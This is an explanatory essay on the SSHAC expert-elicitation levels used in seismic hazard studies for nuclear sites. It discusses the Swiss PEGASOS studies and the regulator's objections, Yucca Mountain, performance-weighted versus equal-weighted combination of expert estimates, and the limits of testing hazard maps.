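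In a Level 1 study, the integrators work mainly from the literature. The reviewers still have to follow the project from its early stages, because an omission found at the end could force the team to repeat almost everything. The NRC objects to people using "Level 1" as a label for any modest hazard study. In its view, many, perhaps most, current hazard studies would not qualify at any level.

In a Level 2 study, the integrators also interview resource and proponent experts in person, by phone or by email. They write up each conversation, and the expert has to confirm in writing that the record is accurate. In a workshop, other specialists would hear what a proponent said and how the integrators responded. The confirmed record partly makes up for their absence from an interview. Past studies have found that paying the experts makes them more likely to complete the exchange. The integrators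 also run a preliminary model and get feedback on it before they finish, which Level 1 does not require.

The NRC chose Level 2 for a study of how to calculate site response. The study aimed to improve the method and inform future guidance, and did not assess the hazard at any particular site.

Cost and time increase most between Levels 2 and 3, when the workshops begin. Sponsors who want something in between can add a workshop to a Level 2 study or have reviewers observe the interviews. They choose the level, preferably after talking to the regulator, by weighing the cost against the facility's importance to safety, the technical difficulty and public concern. Low cost and speed are likely to matter most for an ordinary building, but the sponsor of a new nuclear plant in a geologically complicated area will probably want the more thorough review.

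The NRC expects higher-level studies to be more likely to capture the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. This is plausible because more people have had the chance to notice a missing dataset or challenge a weak argument. But the NRC acknowledges that its descriptions of the levels are subjective and based on experience.

### One team's model or several

Level 3 and Level 4 studies have the same workshops and the same kind of review panel, but differ in who builds the logic tree. In a Level 3 study, the members of each team argue until they all endorse one tree. In a Level 4 study, each expert or small team builds a separate tree, and a technical facilitator/integrator combines them, usually with equal weights.

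Level 3 integrators challenge one another in their working meetings. In a Level 4 study, the facilitator does much of the challenging while meeting each expert separately, typically for two or three days at a time. If the answer to one expert's question would help the others, the facilitator must share it with all of them. At the third workshop, the Level 4 experts defend their models to one another, but nobody has to change an assessment as a result. Level 3 integrators have already agreed on a model by then, so NRC expects the review panel to ask the questions.

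A reader of a Level 4 study can see how far the experts still disagree after discussing the same evidence. A Level 3 logic tree includes the alternatives that the team considers defensible, but it does not show whether one member would have weighted them very differently. If a forceful colleague has persuaded that member to agree, the reviewers who attended the working meetings are the outsiders best placed to notice.

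However, separate trees quickly become unwieldy. If every tree has 1,000 paths, one source tree and one ground motion tree give a million combinations, while four source trees and five ground motion trees give 4,000 × 5,000, or 20 million. Real trees are much larger. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study for nuclear plant sites in Switzerland, had four source teams and five ground motion experts, and its final logic tree had about 10²⁶ combinations of branches.

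The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 to give regulators equivalent assurance. Level 4 costs somewhat more and is harder to schedule, so most sponsors of nuclear studies in the United States have chosen Level 3.

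## What happened when the procedure was used?

The owners of Switzerland's nuclear plants have paid for two Level 4 studies of the same four sites. A risk analyst at one of the plants attacked the first study in print, and the Swiss regulator rejected the results of the second. By then, sponsors in the United States, who had also begun with Level 4, were moving to Level 3.

### PEGASOS

In 1999 the Swiss regulator told the plants' owners to update their seismic hazard assessments, because the existing national study dated from 1975. It wanted a thorough evaluation of the uncertainty and required a Level 4 study. The owners responded with PEGASOS, which ran from 2000 to 2004. According to Hanks and colleagues, it was the first SSHAC study outside the United States and the first with a separate panel for site response.

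The study used 21 evaluators, all of them European. Four teams of three experts built the source models, while five experts worked individually on ground motion and four on site response. The technical facilitator/integrators came from the United States because nobody in Europe had equivalent experience. The study's technical leaders, Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, reported the results in July 2004 in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*.

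The logic tree had roughly 10²⁶ combinations, partly because of how the facilitators treated the experts. Christian Sprecher, who co-wrote the report, later said that experts were "rewarded" for adding branches and "harassed" for having few. To make the ground motion part manageable, the project sampled the experts' full trees and built a simpler composite tree with about the same center, body and range, but nobody can trace how one of the original branches affects the hazard. Years later, analysts also made a simplified version of the whole hazard model, which the evaluators did not build or review. It cut calculation times by a factor of about 100.

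Julian Bommer, one of the ground motion experts, said that the change he and his colleagues most wanted was earlier and more detailed feedback on what mattered for the hazard. The feedback came after they had spent too much time on secondary issues. The ground motion experts also learned late about some of the source teams' assumptions, which added to their work and delayed the project.

The regulator accepted that PEGASOS had followed the procedure but thought its range of results might be somewhat too wide. It mainly blamed the decision to have separate panels assess shaking on rock and shaking on soil.

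### Klügel's attack and the reply

Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, objected to both the method and the numbers. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (2005), he tested preliminary PEGASOS results against benchmarks and reported that they failed. He also disputed how the study handled uncertainty. He does not seem to have suspected the sponsors of interfering. In *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (2016), he described the scientists in the Swiss studies as well known and completely independent of the sponsors.

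Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* that his validation exercises did not validate anything. In their view, he had only made other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, and the results had no particular significance. They called some of his arguments about uncertainty misconceived. They also pointed out that readers would find it hard to judge his criticism because the PEGASOS report was not yet public.

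Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Klügel's employer had to show that its plant could withstand whatever shaking the study calculated. The ten people who signed the reply included the study's technical leaders and several of its evaluators. Roger Musson, for example, belonged to the source team whose model he and two co-authors later described in *Preparing a seismic hazard model for Switzerland* (Musson, Sellami and Brustle, 2009).

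Observations would not have settled the argument either, at least for the rare shaking that matters most to a nuclear plant, though the defenders were right that a second calculation is not an observation. Suppose a study puts the frequency of some strong level of shaking at one in 10,000 per year. If that is correct, a perfect record covering 1,000 years has a 90% chance of containing no such shaking. If the true frequency is one in 30,000, the chance is 97%. An analyst who finds no such shaking therefore learns very little about which figure is correct. Records can test the curve much better for weak, frequent shaking, but a model that fits those records can still be wrong about rare events.

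### The refinement project

The utilities then paid for a second study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project. Renault's *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* explains that they hoped to reduce the uncertainty with more data and newer science, especially on ground motion. The experts held their first workshop in September 2008, and the project submitted its summary report in December 2013. The work took longer than PEGASOS had, although it started from existing models. An initial research phase overran, and the utilities added sites for new plants and then dropped them after the Fukushima accident. About halfway through, two ground motion experts resigned and one person replaced them.

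The regulator, by then called the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI), reviewed the project from the start. ENSI (2015) praised the work on ground motion and soil. The project had measured soil properties at the sites and avoided counting the variability from local soil twice. One expert sat on both panels, which helped each panel notice problems that concerned the other.

ENSI, however, rejected the source model and therefore the hazard results. The project had planned only a limited update of the sources because everyone expected the effect to be small. This was an odd priority, since six of the regulator's nine comments on PEGASOS had concerned the source model or its connections with the other parts. The sources also did change the hazard. At the Beznau plant, the shaking on rock with an annual frequency of one in 10,000 fell by 22%, 42%, 12% and 12% under the four source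 teams' models.

ENSI traced much of the reduction to a new earthquake catalogue. Swiss seismologists had changed how they converted local magnitudes, which come from instruments in the region, into moment magnitudes. Above magnitude 4, the new values were 0.1 lower. With *b* equal to 1, that alone reduces the number of earthquakes above any given magnitude by about 21%.

The new conversion was curved below magnitude 4, so earthquake counts that followed the straight line of the Gutenberg-Richter law on the old scale would not follow it on the new one. All four teams wanted to fit only the straight part, but there were too few larger earthquakes, so they included events down to magnitude 3.0 or 2.7. In ENSI's view, this made *b* too high and the predicted number of large earthquakes too low. The error grows with magnitude. If two lines give the same number of earthquakes above magnitude 3,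 but one has a *b* of 0.9 and the other 1.0, the second gives fewer than half as many above 6.5.

ENSI also compared the resulting rates with geological evidence. For earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 within 50 kilometres of Gösgen, the average repeat time had risen from about 3,500 years in PEGASOS to about 9,000 years. For the source around Basel alone, it was 15,000 years. An earthquake of about magnitude 6.6 struck Basel in 1356, and geologists who dug trenches across a nearby fault had found signs of five such earthquakes in the past 11,500 to 13,200 years.

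The project's technical leaders, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015), replied in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP* that the source teams had considered the trenches. Most teams had decided that the interpretation of that fault was not a reliable guide to how often Basel has large earthquakes, partly because the sizes of prehistoric earthquakes are so uncertain. Their models included the trench-based rates but also gave significant weight to the lower rates that the earthquake catalogue implied.

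The SSHAC process allows evaluators to discount evidence this way if they give reasons. ENSI's stronger complaint was that the teams had chosen the inputs one at a time and had not seen early enough what the inputs implied together. The 1980s experts who gave Livermore *a* and *b* separately had a similar problem.

### Did the source teams get enough feedback?

ENSI said the teams first saw their combined earthquake rates in May 2013, two years after finishing their models, when they could no longer change anything. The PEGASOS experts had discussed similar plots at a workshop in 2003. ENSI also thought the project should have held another workshop once the new catalogue's importance was clear.

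Abrahamson and Coppersmith called these criticisms unfounded. They listed meetings from 2008 on at which the teams had discussed the magnitude conversion. They said the teams had also received earthquake rates for their own source zones and calculations of the effect on the hazard. They considered the combined plots from 2013 less informative, because the 50-kilometre circles cut across the zones the teams had defined. They also pointed out that a third source workshop had taken place, in February 2010.

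Their own timeline weakens this last reply. After the February workshop, the teams kept requesting calculations and developing their models until August 2011, with no further workshop where they could challenge one another's final choices. The project did not ignore the conversion problem, but giving each team separate feedback does not replace a discussion among all of them. A rate for a whole region can also show that a model is implausible, even if nobody used that region to build it.

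The two sides also disagreed about how to treat the uncertainty in the catalogue. ENSI suggested including the old and new catalogues as weighted branches. Abrahamson and Coppersmith objected that the new one had replaced the old one, and that the teams had already included the uncertainty in each earthquake's magnitude. Their argument against giving weight to outdated data is good, but ENSI's underlying worry is harder to dismiss, because very few large earthquakes constrained the 0.1 shift. An error in the conversion moves all the magnitudes in the same direction, so it doesn't partly cancel across a catalogue as random errors in individual magnitudes do.

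### Two versions of the rules

Each source team had to estimate the largest earthquake its sources could produce. For the zone containing the Leibstadt plant, two teams put over 90% of the weight on values below magnitude 6.1. A third team's distribution started only at magnitude 6, and the fourth team's peaked at 7. ENSI thought the distributions should have overlapped more, since the teams were all trying to represent the same informed community, and took the mismatch as a sign that the teams had not talked to each other enough.

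Abrahamson and Coppersmith replied that representing the community was no longer the goal. Under the NRC's 2012 wording, each team has to justify its own model and need not agree with the others. They also said that the teams had drawn their zones differently and were not estimating quite the same thing, and that one reason to choose Level 4 is to find out how much the result depends on the choice of team.

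The NRC had called the new wording a clarification, but in Switzerland it affected whether the same four distributions counted as a warning sign or a normal result. ENSI found the 2012 guidelines useful, but the 1997 report was still the official standard under Swiss rules. Even under the newer goal, a team that nearly excludes magnitude 7 should be able to explain why another team considers it the most likely maximum. Different zone boundaries may explain some of that gap, but the distributions alone cannot show how much.

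The reviewers' role was just as contentious. Under the 2012 guidelines, a participatory peer review panel should judge whether the evaluators have justified their models and weights, but should not judge the weights in detail. Abrahamson and Coppersmith accused ENSI's team of offering its own technical interpretations, failing to follow the project continually and lacking familiarity with the guidance. ENSI's report cites written comments made during the project, in which ENSI had already asked for more work on maximum magnitudes, earthquake rates and the conversion.

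ENSI was also in an awkward position because it was both the peer reviewer and the regulator. A peer reviewer can accept a model it would not have built if the reasons are adequate, but a regulator has to decide whether it trusts the number enough to base safety requirements on it. ENSI looked more closely at the source model late in the project because most of the change in hazard had come from the part that had received the least effort. That seems a sensible reason for a regulator to investigate, whatever limits apply to a review panel.

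### A hybrid model higher than both its parents

Abrahamson and Coppersmith defended the refined results by comparing them with two other studies. The median hazard was close to that of PEGASOS, but the range was narrower. The results also resembled those of the Swiss Seismological Service's new national model. Abrahamson and Coppersmith concluded that addressing ENSI's criticisms of the sources could change the hazard only slightly.

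The comparison with PEGASOS is weak evidence because the two studies had the same technical leaders and the refinement teams started from the PEGASOS sources. ENSI also noted that the mean hazard was generally lower than in PEGASOS, even where the medians were comparable. The national model was more independent, so agreement with it should be stronger evidence.

ENSI then combined the national model's sources with the refinement project's ground motion and soil models. It reports in *PEGASOS*, a notice about its decision, that this hybrid gave a higher hazard than either original model. In May 2016 ENSI ordered the plants to use the hybrid results and to update their safety analyses between 2018 and 2020.

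Two models can agree overall because their differences cancel. In an invented example, model A has one damaging earthquake near the site every 1,000 years, with a 20% chance of shaking the site above some level. Model B has two, each with a 10% chance. Both models give a frequency of one in 5,000 per year for shaking above that level, but combining B's earthquakes with A's shaking gives one in 2,500. The Swiss models must have differed in roughly this way for the hybrid to exceed both of them, so their agreement could not show that the refinement project's sources were sound.

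One weakness of the hybrid is that no team of integrators developed its two halves together, though choices in one half may have depended on choices in the other. ENSI had already complained that the project never provided a check that its own source and ground motion teams treated magnitude consistently. Such a check is more important when the sources come from another study.

### Yucca Mountain and the limits of the calculation

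Before PEGASOS, the US Department of Energy had already used Level 4 in a large study of the earthquake hazard at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it planned to bury radioactive waste. Hanks and colleagues recount that six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources and seven experts assessed the ground motion. The study took four years and finished in 1998. The experts could draw on 15 years of earlier fieldwork, and the source teams visited the faults.

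The ground motion experts had to estimate individual values. A typical task was to estimate the median shaking from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake on a fault of a certain type and tilt, 4 kilometres from the site. The answers gave well-defined distributions, but a complete model needed an enormous number of answers. In PEGASOS, experts instead weighted whole ground motion models by scientific merit. This was easier to carry out and easier for outsiders to follow, although the weights were more subjective.

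A problem then arose in the Yucca Mountain study when analysts extended the results to an annual frequency of one in 100 million, far lower than a power plant study normally needs. The calculated shaking became extremely large. This can happen because ground motion models treat shaking as random, with no upper limit. Suppose that most of the hazard comes from an earthquake that occurs on average once every 10,000 years, and that the natural logarithm of its shaking follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. An annual frequency of one in 100 million then corresponds to the strongest 1 in 10,000 of that earthquake's possible shaking levels, which are more than nine times the median.

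Rock may break before it can transmit such extreme shaking. The Department of Energy funded a five-year programme on extreme ground motion, and PEGASOS asked its experts to set maximum values for rock and soil. The panel would have had difficulty preventing the problem without knowing at the start how rare the events of interest would be. Kevin Coppersmith, who had facilitated Level 4 studies, advised sponsors to work out all the likely uses of the results in advance.

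### Experts who keep advocating

Hanks and colleagues based their lessons on workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers, including evaluators, reviewers and sponsors. Two of the five authors, Abrahamson and Coppersmith, had led the Swiss studies. They broadly favour the procedure, so the problems they admit are more telling.

Hanks and colleagues say that earth scientists who have built their reputations on being right when their rivals were wrong do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators. Participants in the workshops disagreed about whether experts can put their own models aside. Bommer thought that the PEGASOS ground motion panel had avoided the problem because its members did not mainly work on ground motion models and had none of their own to defend. He said that replacing any one of them with certain difficult colleagues could have sabotaged the whole process.

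The procedure worked less well in the later Swiss project. ENSI observed that the ground motion and soil experts mostly kept to proponents' views and seemed hesitant when they had to represent the wider community. They had been assigned the role of evaluator in a Level 4 study and had experienced facilitators, so assigning the role evidently does not ensure that people perform it.

There is little evidence that the roles changed anyone's judgment. Hanks and colleagues say that experts' thinking evolved through discussion and feedback, but they describe no case of a proponent withdrawing a model. NRC's guidance for radioactive waste had asked projects to record each expert's first assessment and the reasons for every revision. The Department of Energy declined to do this in a later study at Yucca Mountain, because experts who had to explain every change might stick to their early views. Hanks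 and colleagues agree with that decision. Leaving out the record may well make experts more willing to change their minds, but it also makes it hard for later researchers to count the cases in which they did.

### Too few facilitators and too many gaps

Facilitators have to understand the science well enough for the experts to treat them as peers, and they have to keep any forceful person, including themselves, from taking over. Few people qualify. Hanks and colleagues estimate that only five or six of the several dozen ground motion specialists in the United States stand out as leaders, and the same people had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years. Jeffrey Kimball, another workshop participant, said that many organisations think they would make a good facilitator or integrator, and asked whether they had even read the SSHAC report.

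This scarcity also weakens the argument that independent studies support each other. If the same few people facilitate, evaluate and review most of the large projects, they may carry the same assumptions from one to the next. Hanks and colleagues wanted younger scientists to attend workshops as observers so they could learn the work.

Level 4 studies usually took three to four years. The experts worked in short bursts and could forget a great deal during the long gaps between them. Walter Arabasz, a source expert, said the interruptions led to lapses of attention to critical details. He suggested something closer to a camp, where experts would concentrate on the problem together, though he also wanted them to have time to reconsider.

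Shortening the schedule can cause different problems. Kenneth Campbell, a ground motion specialist, warned that tight deadlines sometimes force a facilitator to make decisions alone, with no time for feedback. James Brune, a peer reviewer, recalled people agreeing that a suggestion might be important and then saying there was no time to investigate it. Hanks and colleagues recommended compiling the data and running preliminary calculations before the experts start, then holding the workshops closer together on dates everyone has agreed to in advance.

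### Why sponsors moved to Level 3

EPRI chose Level 3 for a study of ground motion in the eastern United States to avoid the cost of Level 4. The table below compares that study with other early ones.

| Study | Level | Time | Evaluators or integrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, volcanoes (1996) | 4 | 3 years | 10 |
| Yucca Mountain, earthquakes (1998) | 4 | 4 years | 6 teams of 3, plus 7 |
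| PEGASOS (2004) | 4 | 4 years | 4 teams of 3, plus 9 |
| EPRI ground motion (2004) | 3 | 4 years | 3 |
| Yucca Mountain, volcano update (2008) | 4 | 4 years | 8 |
| Central and eastern US sources (2012) | 3 | 2 years planned | About 15 |

EPRI's study took as long as PEGASOS, even though it had only three integrators and did not cover earthquake sources. This was partly because proponents reviewed the integrators' models at several workshops, which moved the project towards something between Levels 3 and 4. Proponents can usefully point out that an integrator has misunderstood their work. But if they also review the final model, they may regain some of the influence over the weights that the procedure was meant to take away.

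The next big Level 3 study covered earthquake sources across the central and eastern United States. NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy sponsored it to replace the source model from EPRI's 1980s study. It began in September 2008 and used three workshops and a single team of about 15 seismologists, geologists and hazard analysts. The sponsors planned to finish in September 2010, but NRC did not publish the model until 2012, as NUREG-2115.

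In that study, the leader and all the team's members also shared intellectual ownership of the model. At the 2008 workshops, Coppersmith had said that a key weakness of Level 3 was that none of the experts involved owned the results. Shared ownership makes it harder for members to disown a weight they dislike.

A regional model can save money because many plants can use it. NRC describes using a Level 3 or 4 study for a whole region, then cheaper Level 2 studies to refine the results for individual sites. It also expects well-documented models to last longer, since analysts can check the old assumptions against new data and decide whether the model still holds. For an owner with several plants, these advantages may matter more than the difference in cost between Levels 3 and 4.

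The large regional model also became a reference for other projects. Abrahamson and Coppersmith cited it to defend the Swiss source teams, who had used the same depth model and a similar way of carrying uncertainty in individual magnitudes into the earthquake rates. This shows that the Swiss teams followed accepted practice, but it is not independent confirmation of their approach, because methods and people move between these projects.

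No experiment established that Level 3 is as good as Level 4. In 2009, Hanks and colleagues still thought that a study's credibility increased with its level, and that several evaluators' models gave more confidence than one team's. They also said that a result could be verified only by repeating the whole process with different experts, and perhaps different facilitators, which nobody had done. The NRC's later view that the two levels give equivalent assurance is based on experience and regulatory judgment. Swiss rules continued to specify Level 4.

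### From earthquakes to other hazards

The NRC has published a version of the procedure for flooding, NUREG/CR-7292. The Department of Energy had made the first transfer to another hazard much earlier, to estimate how likely a volcano was to disrupt the repository at Yucca Mountain. The project selected ten experts from 70 candidates and kept the main features of Level 4, including workshops, field trips and a facilitator who combined the experts' separate assessments. Unlike the seismic results, its result went into a model of how the repository would perform over 10,000 years.

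A few years after the experts finished in 1996, new magnetic surveys by aircraft suggested that old volcanic centres might lie buried under the sediment west of the mountain. If so, the experts had worked from an incomplete list of past eruptions, and discussion among them could not have revealed the omission.

The Department of Energy and NRC agreed to collect more magnetic data, drill into the suspected centres and date the rock. The update took four years, including one set aside for drilling. The facilitators were the same as before, but the eight experts on the new panel assessed the hazard from the beginning rather than adjusting the 1996 figures. They used everything geologists had learned since then.

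## Is an integrating team better than combining experts' numbers?

The main alternative to an integrating team is to question each expert separately and combine the answers with a formula. No expert then has to persuade the others, and outsiders can check the arithmetic. NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) cites a review by Clemen and Winkler, who found that the two approaches performed about equally well and that simple averages also did well. The case for integrators is stronger when the experts have to build a model, or work out what the question means, before anyone can give a number.

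### Equal weights and performance weights

The simplest formula averages the experts' probabilities with equal weight, but the analyst still has to choose which kind of average to use. If one expert puts the probability of an event at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 20, while the geometric mean is 1 in 100. According to research that NRC summarises, geometric averaging works best when experts are independent and well calibrated, and loses its advantage as they become more dependent on one another. The analyst therefore has to judge the experts' independence and calibration before choosing a formula, even though the formula was meant to avoid such judgments.

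Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), tests the experts instead. The analyst asks them seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

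Calibration measures how well an expert's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. With *N* seed questions, let *s* be the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* the share that should have:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* × sum over the intervals of *s* ln(*s*/*p*))

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

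Information measures how narrow the expert's distributions are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a plausible range. If *r* is the fraction of that range that an interval covers, then:

information = sum over the intervals of *p* ln(*p*/*r*), averaged over the questions

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. In the following invented example, three experts answer 20 questions whose answers could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The percentiles shown are typical of each expert's answers.

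| Expert | Percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 65% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 35% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | under 0.1% |

C sounds the most precise, but half the true answers fell outside C's 90% ranges. Such overconfidence is common. NRC cites a study in which people's 90% ranges contained the right answer only 30 to 60% of the time. Equal weighting would give C a third of the weight. The classical model gives C almost none, and would give C none at all if the analyst set a minimum calibration score. B keeps a substantial weight despite some overconfidence because B's ranges are much narrower than A's.

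### Do performance weights work on new questions?

Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, describe the classical model as "quite successful" in risk assessment. But an analyst who tests the model on the same seed questions used to set the experts' weights will overestimate how well it performs. The relevant test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights.

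In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen took data from 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the experts' performance weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights showed no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test was biased, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the test then applies the higher weight to that same question.

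*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. It used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

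However, their measure of success was calibration times information. On the test questions, performance weights had only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but about twice the information, so they won by giving narrower ranges. This is valuable if the user needs a precise estimate and can accept slightly worse calibration, but a nuclear regulator worried about the tail of a distribution might prefer equal weights. It also matters that one of the two authors invented the model, though the data come from many separate panels.

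These tests still cover only seed questions. The quantities a study sets out to estimate usually remain unknown, so researchers can rarely check whether an expert who did well on the seeds also did well on those quantities. Two of the projects in which NRC tried out its guidance show how hard it can be to find questions similar to the study's own, although they used the questions for training and not to set weights. In one, experts on fire damage to electrical cables had to predict results at the 2012 Olympics, and several skipped the exercise because they didn't think it was relevant. In the other, experts practised on fairly large probabilities before estimating valve failure rates of around one in 100 million per hour.

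### What experts learn from one another

Anyone who combines experts' numbers with a formula assumes that the experts understand the question and have an answer to it. NRC found that this was often untrue. In one of its projects, on leaks from a reactor's cooling system into the connected piping, experts had to estimate how often two valves in series would fail from a common cause. They had been trained and interviewed individually, but their differing ideas of what "common cause failure" meant came to light only when they presented their estimates to one another. The lead integrator then asked them all to use the definition in the risk model that their estimates would go into. Livermore's experts had no such opportunity to find and resolve differences in how they understood the questions.

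In another project, experts had to estimate how likely a certain condition in a control room was to lead to a human error. Several thought they were being asked how often the condition occurred. The lead integrator explained the question repeatedly, but one expert still answered the wrong question, and the integrator left that estimate out.

A formula for combining experts' numbers would have included the estimate even though it answered a different question. Suppose that three experts correctly estimate a 10% chance of an error, while a fourth instead gives the frequency of the condition, 0.1%. Their average is about 7.5%, which is wrong for both questions. Weighting the experts by performance might not help, because the fourth expert could have done very well on the seed questions.

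Experts may also have no number in mind when the study starts. Some experts in the control-room project said they had no idea what their very low probabilities meant. After the lead integrator trained them on such probabilities, they could explain their reasoning and their estimates became more consistent, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. In the cable project, some experts said they had no basis for giving numbers even when they had opinions about what would happen. Most grew more comfortable with the task, but the panel continued to group or exclude cases to avoid estimating those with little data.

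Bedford and colleagues point out that elicitation for risk assessment usually concerns precisely defined events, whereas in engineering design the experts do more to define the problem. A seismic source model resembles the design problem, because someone has to decide which faults exist and how they connect before estimating how often each one ruptures. An analyst can average two finished hazard curves by formula, but the experts first have to build the models that produce them. The argument for an integrating team is weaker for a single, well-defined quantity.

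### What a team can hide

Discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct misunderstandings. NRC warns that some biases may be stronger in teams than in individuals. Members may overestimate how much they agree, move together towards more extreme views, or become attached to an earlier group decision. A persuasive colleague can also change people's minds without offering a better technical argument. NRC recommends that experts take turns presenting and reports that this was extremely useful against peer pressure, but gives no measurement of the effect.

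Pressure can also come from outside the panel. In the valve project, NRC staff attended as observers and joined the discussion to explain how they would use the estimates. They had a good reason to speak up, since the experts had misunderstood a term, but the experts felt pressured.

Errors that experts share are harder to notice than one expert dominating the discussion. If five experts' individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.92, so five experts are hardly better than one. Experts questioned separately can also have correlated errors, but discussion may increase the correlation while making the panel more confident, because its members treat their agreement as evidence.

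Seed questions could reveal some of this. If four of five experts give ranges that miss the same known answer, the analyst at least learns that the panel is overconfident about that kind of question. The SSHAC process has no comparable test. Its peer reviewers can notice that a team has ignored a paper or failed to justify a weight, but if they share a mistaken assumption with the team, they will probably find its justification convincing.

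Reviewers caught one likely case of overconfidence in the cable project. The panel had to estimate how likely fire damage was to make equipment operate by itself and how long this would last. It spent most of its time on the first question. For the second, it averaged the experts' inputs into single parameter values and left out the uncertainty about them. The reviewers thought the result probably understated the technical community's range of uncertainty. They could see how the panel had narrowed the range, but they had no score to measure by how much.

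A study can use both discussion and independent estimates. NRC suggests that panels might perform better if their members gave individual estimates before deliberating. In the IDEA protocol, experts estimate privately, discuss their answers and then estimate privately again. The first round records what each expert thought before hearing the others, and comparing the two rounds shows who changed their estimate and in which direction.

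### Does it help to know about bias?

In its 2018 guidelines for hazard studies, NRC treats awareness of cognitive bias as the most effective remedy for it. In its 2024 guidance, however, NRC calls awareness the most common remedy but says it "seems to have little effect", citing studies by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and its own staff's observations of several projects. NRC also cites Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts are as prone to bias as less practised people, and sometimes more so.

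Training can do more if people practise and get feedback. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues compared a training video with computer games that showed players how biased their judgments had been. The games reduced the measured biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two or more months later. The video also helped, but less at first. These results are more encouraging than NRC's summary, but the participants were not specialists estimating rare events in their own field.

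Seismic experts also mostly lack feedback. US weather forecasters, whom NRC mentions as an example of good calibration, find out the next day whether it rained, but a seismologist who estimates an event's frequency at one in 10,000 per year will almost certainly never find out whether the estimate was right.

Interviewers can also reduce bias by changing the task. For example, NRC advises asking for the extremes first, so that experts don't anchor on a best guess. Once an expert has given an upper bound, the interviewer says that the true value turned out to be 10 or 15% higher and asks how that could have happened. If the expert can think of a plausible explanation, the bound was too low and should be revised.

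SSHAC includes measures of this kind. For instance, showing early hazard results only relative to a base case removes a number that the integrators might anchor on. Awareness of bias has a poor record of reducing it, which is a reason to put less trust in a lecture on bias at the start of a workshop, but not to reject the whole process.

### Can observed shaking test the result?

NRC is right that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the right distribution, but evidence can still count against a study. The Swiss regulator, for example, used the dates of prehistoric earthquakes to challenge the rates in the second PEGASOS study.

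Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) make a much broader criticism in *Why Is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) Still Used?* They argue that nobody has validated PSHA with objective tests and that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics. They also point out that many damaging earthquakes, including Spitak, Armenia, in 1988 and Tohoku, Japan, in 2011, struck areas that hazard maps had rated as relatively safe. In their view, no existing method gives reliable estimates of seismic hazard, and governments should openly treat the choice of safety criteria as a political decision.

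Iunio Iervolino had already answered the argument from surprising earthquakes in *Probabilities and Fallacies* (2013). A hazard map gives a level of shaking with a certain chance of being exceeded, such as 10% in 50 years, so some places will exceed it even if the map is right. Among 1,000 independent sites, about 100 should exceed that level in 50 years. Anyone who looks only at the sites of recent disasters will find many of those 100 and few of the other 900.

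This is a good reply to judging the maps by individual earthquakes, but it does not show that the maps are right. Testing that requires counting exceedances over many sites or a long time. Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) did this in *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*. They compared the national maps with a 510-year record of shaking, and did the same with maps that gave every place the same hazard or shuffled the values among places.

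The uniform and shuffled maps did better than the real ones on the fraction of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped value, but the real maps did better on the squared difference between the mapped values and the strongest observed shaking. Only the second measure rewards a map for putting strong shaking in the right places, so the real maps seem to contain useful geographical information, even though their overall levels fitted poorly. This was also an easier test than predicting new earthquakes, because the mapmakers already knew about many of those in the record.

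Such tests provide little evidence about SSHAC in particular, because they concern national maps, while nuclear studies estimate the frequency of much rarer shaking at individual sites. If shaking exceeded a given level at each of 1,000 independent sites with an annual frequency of one in 10,000, observers should see about five exceedances in 50 years. If the true frequency were one in 30,000, they should see between one and two. That difference could begin to show which frequency was right, but far fewer than 1,000 sites have SSHAC studies, and neighbouring sites aren't independent because they shake in the same earthquakes. Even a successful test would support the studies only as a group and could not show which integrating team had chosen its weights well.

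### What NRC's general guidance keeps

The NRC wrote its 2024 guidance for subjects that have no elicitation procedure of their own, and based it mainly on SSHAC. The guidance keeps the resource experts, the workshops, the participatory peer review and the rule that nobody has to agree on a single answer. It doesn't replace the seismic guidelines, and it doesn't specifically cover studies that have to develop or compare models of a complex physical process.

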